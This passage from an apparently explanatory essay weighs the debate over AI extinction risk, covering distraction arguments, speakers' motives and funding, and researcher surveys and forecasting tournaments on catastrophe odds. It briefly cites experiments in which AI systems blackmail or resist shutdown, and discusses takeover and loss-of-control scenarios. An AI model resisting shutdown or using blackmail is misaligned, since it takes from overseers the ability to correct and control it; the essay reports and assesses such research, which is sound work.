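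The philosopher David Thorstad is more concerned about where the money goes. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he said that effective altruists had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from work that saves lives for about $5,000 each and towards high salaries in Silicon Valley and Oxford. He also thinks people worried about extinction have taken over the term "AI safety". A donor who gives to "safety" may not realise that little of the money goes to problems such as the military use of AI.

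After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the science writer Philip Ball complained in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that journalists had hardly asked where the warnings came from. He argues that technology companies have for years cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that the warnings add to it, since only a work of genius could be so dangerous. Ball thinks the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities. He is right that reporters should question people who build AI as closely as anyone else. But the probabilities still matter, because if the chance of extinction really were 10 percent, the warning would deserve attention even if it flattered the people who gave it.

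### Four alleged effects

A critic who claims that talk of extinction distracts people has to show that an effect exists, that the talk caused it, and that it takes something away from work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues apply these tests to four effects that critics often allege: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while calling for self-regulation, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for AI that doesn't exist yet.

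Investment did rise along with the warnings. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT explains both trends, because it excited investors and alarmed people who feared where AI was heading. That is more plausible than the idea that the prospect of extinction attracted investors.

But they go too far in saying there is no evidence of a causal link. In a May 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December. Worry about dangerous AI therefore helped create one of the main competitors in the race, which is close to what Nature said happens between countries. But the people worrying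 were a few founders, years before the public debate that the critics want to stop.

Executives are prominent in the debate. Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries while playing down the risks, so executives' prominence probably comes from money and power, not from talk of extinction. This is a good answer about the cause, but it doesn't address a complaint that Nature quotes from Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, that letters from industry leaders are "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Whatever made company heads prominent, a journalist who covers AI risk by calling them will leave out someone whom the police arrested because of a faulty face-recognition match.

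The evidence on how companies frame the discussion is mixed. In 2023 several of them made voluntary commitments to the White House. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in Scientific American, dismissed these commitments as toothless and said they hinted at theoretical apocalypses instead of real harms. But Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 Google's head, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. They infer that OpenAI would rather restrict discussion of every harm. However, a company could easily silence specific complaints from its staff while its head speaks in general terms about the distant future.

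Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Politicians have since paid more attention to future AI. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 is the kind of proposal the critics had in mind. But two weeks after signing the law on catastrophic risks, Newsom signed one on companion chatbots, partly to protect children, so at least in California, legislating on future risks did not prevent legislating on present harms.

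Even if all four effects are real, they distract from present harms only if attention and resources come from the same limited supply. The Noema essay argues that governments pass only so many laws a year, that researchers have limited time, and that people take cues from one another about what to notice. All this is true, but the time people spend on extinction by AI could come out of time they would have spent on tax policy or football rather than on biased software. One worry about AI might also make people more alert to others.

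### What headlines about extinction did to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025) reports three online experiments they ran with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

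Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as an existential threat, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Some experiments left out some of these questions.

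The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
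| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
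| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Of the seven results about immediate harms, only one went in the direction the distraction claim predicts. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment didn't reproduce the drop. Its unadjusted p-value implies that the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so any distraction was small. The second experiment may have differed because half its participants were British, because each person rated only one immediate harm instead of all of them, or by chance. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms.

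In the third experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This fits the American polls of 2026, in which fears about jobs and misuse usually ranked above fear of the machines themselves.

This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't stop readers from caring about bias or fraud. But the participants rated each danger separately, so they could call all of them serious, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which one to put on the front page. The participants also answered straight after reading five headlines, so we can learn little from their answers about the effect of hearing about doom for years.

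### Laws, searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who looked for signs that present harms had received less attention after that spring's warnings. Grunewald works in AI governance and acknowledges being closer to the people concerned about existential risk than to their critics.

Congress still seemed attentive to present harms. Between June and November 2023, its members introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and several other problems. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the critics' account better, because three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counts this as some evidence of crowding out, but points out that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as environmental summits discuss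 the climate more than litter.

Google searches for prominent critics, their organisations and the harms they study mostly held steady or rose. Grunewald also used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of general interest in AI. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model leaves out other influences on what people search for, and Grunewald calls the evidence weak.

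Grants to the critics' organisations grew. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. DAIR, Gebru's institute, received $1.1 million over two years, compared with an earlier $1 million over three. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Some of these decisions may predate the warnings, because foundations can take months to decide on a grant.

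Grunewald's data rule out a collapse in support for work on present harms in 2023. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing quickly, however, and the data can't show whether work on present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Neither Grunewald nor Hoes and Gilardi measured how lawmakers divided their time, how research funders divided their budgets, or how much space newspapers gave to each danger. Critics such as Nature and Noema are mostly worried about these effects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still describes the question as contested. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, and says that the effects on funding and regulators' attention remain open.

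Comparing committee hearings, grants and news stories from before and after September 2026 would be a better test of whether the concern draws attention from other problems, because the warnings that month were so sudden. Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction, because people who agreed on the size of the risk would have little left to argue about. A tiny risk of extinction deserves hardly any attention even if it takes none from other problems, while a 10 percent risk deserves a great deal even if it takes some.

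Thorstad's complaint about money is different because he is mainly concerned with global health, not other harms from AI. Jacob Haimes, who hosts Into AI Safety, estimated that funders spent roughly $180 million on AI safety in 2024. At $5,000 a life, that money could have saved about 36,000 people, provided the charities could have used it all as effectively. That is a real loss, and anyone who wants donors to accept it needs to believe that AI safety research does some good. But Haimes's estimate also suggests that Thorstad's "billions" is too high, at least for AI safety alone.

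### When a speaker's motives matter

A claim isn't false just because the speaker benefits when people believe it. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone.

Motives do matter when the audience has only the speaker's word to go on. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is extremely dangerous. She then hears a warning from an expert who would have a 60 percent chance of giving it if the danger were real and a 20 percent chance if it weren't. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, she should now think the chance is

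0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25 percent

If she discovers that the expert profits from warnings and would have given this one whether or not the danger was real, both chances are equal and her estimate should go back to 10 percent, not to zero. An interested party's warning is not evidence that the danger is imaginary, though people who dismiss the fear as marketing sometimes treat it that way.

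Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies to Nature's editorial by arguing that organisations that handle risk well ignore attacks on the motives of people who warn them, unless those motives affect the credibility of the advice. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued for hours that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation not to launch, and managers overruled them.

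Price's main principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. From this he concludes that wrongly dismissing the risk from AI would be a much worse mistake than wrongly investigating it, so those who want to set it aside need a very strong case. He thinks Nature didn't have the expertise to make one. The principle supports only a modest form of premise 5, because it gives a reason to listen and investigate but doesn't settle how much of a limited budget the investigation should get. The Challenger comparison is also generous to the people warning about AI. The engineers had designed the rocket and knew how its seals behaved in the cold, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. Price acknowledges that the link between the experts and the danger is less direct with AI.

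Noema's writers call this reasoning a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. They point out that people spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, although a large one could wipe out humanity. Price answers that the wager depends on tiny probabilities, and that experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer if those estimates are at least somewhat reliable, so the argument again depends on how far anyone should trust the experts.

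### Who gains from the fear and who gains from dismissing it

An AI company can profit from warning about its own product. The warning makes the product seem extraordinarily powerful, and it may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, which would have suited a company that could pay for lawyers. In 2024, however, his company, OpenAI, opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks. A skeptic can say that OpenAI always planned to welcome the idea of regulation while resisting specific bills. But a company that resists regulation takes a risk by telling the public that its industry might kill everyone. The nonprofits that sued the leading companies in November 2026 used such warnings against them.

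Critics also ask why people who believe the warnings keep building AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argued in 2023 that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres at once. The usual answer, which Altman gave in his email, is that others will build the technology anyway and might be less careful. This reasoning is coherent but very convenient for someone who wants to build it. Their decision to keep building is therefore weak evidence that they are lying, and a good reason not to rely on their word alone.

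A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in developing the methods behind current AI, left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. He may enjoy the attention, but he isn't promoting an AI product.

Groups that work on AI safety have a different interest, since their staff would lose their jobs if donors decided that the risk was negligible. Much of the money comes from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which by Haimes's estimate provided about $136 million of the $180 million in 2024. This matters even if the researchers are honest, because a donor who is convinced of the danger will mostly hire people who agree. Thorstad told the podcast that he had held a post paid for mainly by effective altruists and was on a grant from another funder of safety work, the Survival and Flourishing Fund.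 He argues that his funders' main fear is exaggerated, so his funding is no reason to discount what he says, and perhaps a small reason to give it more weight.

Other people gain if the public dismisses the risk. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he criticised speculation about future AI at the time of the 2023 summit. One of the four writers of the Noema essay is a vice president at Google. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a "category error". His firm has large investments in AI, and in 2025 it helped start Leading the Future, a political group with over $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict regulation of AI. Private investors put about $150 billion into AI in 2024, more than 800 times Haimes's figure for safety. Most of these investors would lose money if governments halted development.

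Academic critics like Gebru have no such investments, though they too depend on foundations and compete for public attention. Discounting everyone who has an interest would leave few people to listen to. It makes more sense to ask whether each person would have said the same thing if they had believed the opposite. Meta's head of public affairs would probably have played down the existential risk either way, and the head of a company about to sell shares would probably have called its models powerful either way. A professor who gives up a job to issue a warning, or who publishes against the views of the people who pay him, probably believes what he says.

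### The community behind the warnings

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace both the fear of superintelligence and the ambition to build it to a group of related movements, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism (the project of improving humans through technology), effective altruism, and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their argument, says that the ideas motivating much of the work on AGI come from the twentieth-century British and American eugenics movements. It also says that racist, sexist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people who build AGI, and that these people harm marginalised groups and centralise power while using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. On this account, those who fear superintelligence and those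 who want it as soon as possible have much the same vision of the future.

The history is little help in judging whether the core argument is sound, though it may explain why some wealthy people find superintelligence so fascinating. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener warned about machines beyond human control decades before effective altruism or longtermism existed. In Vael Gates's interviews, more than half of the researchers who accepted the argument about misaligned systems had never heard of AI alignment, so they can't have picked up the idea by joining the movement. The acronym also groups people who want opposite things. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for well-defined tasks instead of attempting AGI, which in practice puts them closer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to halt the attempt, than to the companies.

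In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. To study how it produces its beliefs, they examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A typical member might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a student group, take a job at an AI company on the community's advice, and read safety research on its forums after work. Funding helped the community grow, including grants in 2022 from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed that year. The notes to a later podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe a field that sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, and trace much of that urgency to American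 fear of China.

This criticism is more useful than the one about eugenics because it affects how much weight to give to agreement. If twenty people have read the same books, discussed them on the same forums and taken money from the same donor, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of twenty people who reached the conclusion separately. The same is true of any field to some extent. Climate scientists also share textbooks, conferences and funders, but they can check their theories against long temperature records. Until recently, people who worried about superintelligence had nothing similar.

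Outside criticism can partly make up for this. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by forming their own intellectual community, these researchers escaped some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Thorstad says that when he began writing about AI risk, people kept asking him to respond to forum posts and chats instead of peer-reviewed papers. He was also disheartened by *AI 2027*, which he thought was designed to spread quickly and lacked enough supporting research. His standard is reasonable for philosophy, but AI now changes faster than journals can review papers about it. The experiments on blackmail and shutdown are a better answer to the charge of insularity, because outsiders can repeat them and some have criticised their design.

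### Treating present and future harms together

Several writers think the two sides should stop competing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the problem is bias, privacy or runaway machines. Their proposal would undo the capture of the term "AI safety" that Thorstad complains about. Funders would then judge each project by how much harm it might prevent, though they would still have to estimate how likely extinction is.

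Some measures help with both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, give outside audits and human oversight as examples. An auditor with access to a model can test whether it discriminates against job applicants and whether it lies to its operators. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group on the critics' side, says in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks extreme positions about superintelligence get in the way of governing AI well.

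A more ambitious proposal is that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, suggest that already documented effects of AI could make other disasters more likely. For instance, if social media recommendation systems spread false reports during a crisis between nuclear powers, they might raise the chance of war even if no AI system had the goal of causing one.

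The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh built on this by distinguishing two types of existential risk. A "decisive" risk is a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An "accumulative" risk builds up as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks, lost jobs and loss of trust worsen one another and weaken a society's institutions. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this view, someone who works to counter disinformation may also be reducing existential risk.

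Kasirzadeh's account doesn't explain why an accumulative catastrophe would be permanent and worldwide, and the core argument has the same gap at premise 4, about a takeover. Wars, plagues and depressions have badly damaged many societies, but most of those societies recovered or were replaced by others. A successful explanation would give a reason to worry about AI, but it wouldn't justify the fear of superintelligence, because an accumulative catastrophe doesn't depend on superintelligence.

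The people most exposed to present harms may find that neither side of the debate describes their situation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* discusses a British House of Lords committee's warning that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The paper objects that this list of immediate dangers doesn't describe the harms to poorer countries well either. Kenya, for example, suffered from misinformation wars before large language models existed.

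Sometimes the two aims conflict, and a broader definition of safety can't resolve the conflict. Noema's example is the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and run them. A government that fears a system beyond human control has reason to restrict open release, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. But the restriction would make it harder for outsiders to examine models for bias and strengthen the few companies that already dominate the market.

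## How likely researchers and forecasters think a catastrophe is

There are no past cases from which to calculate the odds of a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI, so every estimate is a judgment. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Klainerman cites higher estimates from two AI researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

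Averaging these estimates would make little sense. Williams's figure is for a world in which nobody intervenes, so his overall estimate could be much lower. Journalists are also more likely to quote someone whose number is alarming. In surveys, many people at least answer the same question, but the results still range from below half a percent to about 50 percent.

| Respondents | When | Event | By | Median | Mean |
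|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Oct 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| 655 AI researchers | Oct 2023 | the same | within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 661 AI researchers | Oct 2023 | the same, because people cannot control AI | no date | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2,704 AI researchers | Oct 2023 | "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if machines outdo people at every task | long run | 5% | 9% |
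| Tournament superforecasters | Jun–Oct 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Tournament AI experts | Jun–Oct 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% | – |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | May–Jun 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | May–Jun 2026 | the same | 2100 | 10% | – |
| 59 AI safety leaders | Feb 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
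| 241 language models | Nov 2026 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | 10% | 10.2% |

### The AI Impacts survey of researchers

The most quoted expert estimate is the 5 percent in the first row. It comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023, the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. It offered each person $50, and 2,778 took part. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the results in 2025.

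AI Impacts asked each researcher for one of three probabilities, chosen at random: that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment (the main question), that they will do so within 100 years, or that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause it.

The main version produced a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean was much higher because most researchers gave low figures but a minority gave very high ones. For example, ten hypothetical answers of 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 70 percent would have a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent. Without the two highest, the mean would be below 6 percent.

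The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean gives every researcher's answer equal weight, so its usefulness depends heavily on how seriously one takes the people who answered 50 percent or more. Neither figure represents a consensus. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so a headline that says "researchers" see a 5 percent risk leaves out wide disagreement.

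The differences between the three versions are a reason not to read the numbers too precisely. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet researchers who read the version about loss of control gave a median of 10 percent, while those who read the general version gave 5 percent. The means differ by about 3 percentage points, which chance would not easily produce in groups of this size. The estimates were probably higher because a specific cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

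AI Impacts also asked researchers to assume that someone will build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9 percent. One would expect it to be higher than the 16 percent for extinction or disempowerment, since "extremely bad" is at least as broad a category and the question assumes that the machines will be built. Having to assign a probability to each of the five outcomes may have reminded people of the alternatives to catastrophe.

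The risk estimates also hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT was released between the two surveys and researchers' forecast for when machines would outdo people at everything was 13 years earlier in the second. Either the researchers thought the danger had little to do with how soon such machines arrive, or they gave a rough figure without connecting it to their other expectations.

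By the end of 2026, the 2023 answers were dated. The same researchers had expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but an OpenAI model solved one, Navier–Stokes, within three years. They might now estimate a higher risk because AI has advanced so fast, or a lower one because they have seen more of how it behaves. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *FAQ* describes the results as "coming soon", but the group does not appear to have published them.

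### Whether the questions and the sample exaggerate the risk

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions require respondents to assume that someone will build a machine that outperforms people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He argues that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

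This is a fair criticism of the question with five outcomes. But the three extinction questions don't require that assumption, and a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible could answer zero. Those questions produced higher means than the five-outcome question, so the assumption can't explain the 5 percent.

Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to answer. He argues that asking about extinction suggests that serious people consider it possible, which may discourage respondents from answering zero. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, objects that the survey never said how AI would cause extinction. Respondents who imagine different mechanisms are estimating the likelihood of different events.

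AI Impacts concedes much of this. In its FAQ, it calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and says it is unclear how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction. It defends the survey on more modest grounds, saying that people have often claimed nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Thousands of answers refute that claim, even if none of the numbers is accurate.

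Other critics are more concerned about who answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, notes that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose members might worry more about present harms. Open Philanthropy funded the survey and also pays for much of the work on AI safety. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that she has written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments. Earlier sections drew on that piece, which lists gaps in the case for existential risk, and it makes her unlikely to be a propagandist for one side.

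The survey's low response rate matters more than its funding, since 85 percent of the people invited did not respond. On the question with five outcomes, 57.8 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. For the median of everyone invited to be 5 percent or more, at least 49 percent of nonrespondents would have had to give that answer too. The headline figure therefore holds for the whole group only if nonrespondents were not much less worried than respondents.

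AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that its survey mainly attracted researchers who were already worried about AI. The invitation said the survey was about the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of people who answered any questions finished the survey, so the questions about extinction didn't drive many away. The group's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, and their median estimate was also 5 percent. AI Impacts also found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher estimates and were less likely to respond, which would bias the result downwards.

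These checks make a huge distortion unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. A true median of 2 or 3 percent would fit them fairly well.

### Why few researchers name extinction as their main worry

A larger survey, in which University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them most about AI, seems to have produced different results. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that they wanted to learn whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflects what researchers think. The team collected the answers in summer 2024 (*Visions, values, voices*, 2025).

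The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation classed 3.4 percent of the 3,718 answers as being about existential risk, 4.0 percent about alignment and control, and 1.0 percent about disempowerment. An answer could fall under more than one heading, so at most 8.4 percent were about the dangers in the core argument. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by other misuse and misinformation.

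A researcher might see a 5 percent chance of human extinction or disempowerment decades from now and still worry more about misinformation, which is certain and already here. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 percent of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the 11 possible problems they were asked about.

Skeptics can still find some support in the UCL result. Someone who firmly believed there was a 5 percent chance of losing everything might be expected to mention it first. Few respondents did, which suggests that many people who answer "5 percent" in a survey are guessing loosely rather than reporting a belief that affects how they think about their field. The result also suggests that most researchers would not make extinction their top priority, which is a separate question from how likely they think it is.

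The UCL survey also has weaknesses. Its response rate was 4 percent, and one person sorted most of the answers into categories. AI Impacts makes the comparison in its own favour, but it is right that such a low response rate leaves even more room for unusual respondents to dominate the results.

### The tournament of 2022

Experts in a subject aren't necessarily good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought 89 experts together with 80 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and discussed both in teams. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting what the others would say.

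The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups disagreed about AI more than about any other danger and were closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that discussion hardly changed either group's views.

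These figures are lower than those from the AI Impacts survey partly because they cover only extinction. A future in which machines rule over billions of living people would not count. Superforecasters gave a median estimate of 2.13 percent for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, nearly six times their median for extinction. Participants who thought extinction unlikely argued that killing people in remote places would be extremely difficult and that a machine would have little reason to do it.

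Superforecasters' doubts about premise 1 of the core argument explain some of the remaining gap between them and the experts. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction more than quadrupled, to 1 percent. Much of their lower concern therefore came from doubting that powerful AI would arrive in time to cause extinction. Even on that assumption, they were less worried than the experts.

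The tournament also asked participants how they would divide an additional $10,000 for reducing existential risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, ahead of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, though the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below half a percent.

Neither group was a random sample. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 42 percent of the experts, who included specialists in other dangers, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the announcement notes that about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those most interested in catastrophe. Some participants also complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

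### How the tournament's forecasts held up

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The AI questions covered three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

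| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid progress in language models lay behind all four results, so they were not independent, and someone who misjudged that trend would have been wrong four times. If the results had been independent, multiplying the probabilities would give about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts would then fit what happened some 65 times better.

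This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' doubts about how fast AI would advance. It bears less directly on whether advanced AI would kill people, since a forecaster who was wrong about a mathematics contest could still be right about how hard it is to wipe out humanity. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters about green technology, though both groups expected too much progress. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

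On the questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of long-term risks, so short-term accuracy doesn't show which extinction estimate to trust. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. These comparisons will become more informative as more questions are settled, and the next large set is due in 2030. One of those questions is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

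### Slow and rapid progress in the 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the subject in the ninth wave of its LEAP survey, this time defining the event as an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. To separate doubts about progress from doubts about danger, the institute had forecasters consider different scenarios for AI in 2030. These included slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

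| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes that its scenario happens, so an overall estimate would also need a probability for each scenario. Someone who gave rapid progress a one in four chance, and otherwise expected the slow scenario, would arrive at 4 percent by 2100. The fivefold difference between the rows shows that these experts think the danger depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. Both the optimists and the pessimists among them wrote that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed hundreds of millions of people.

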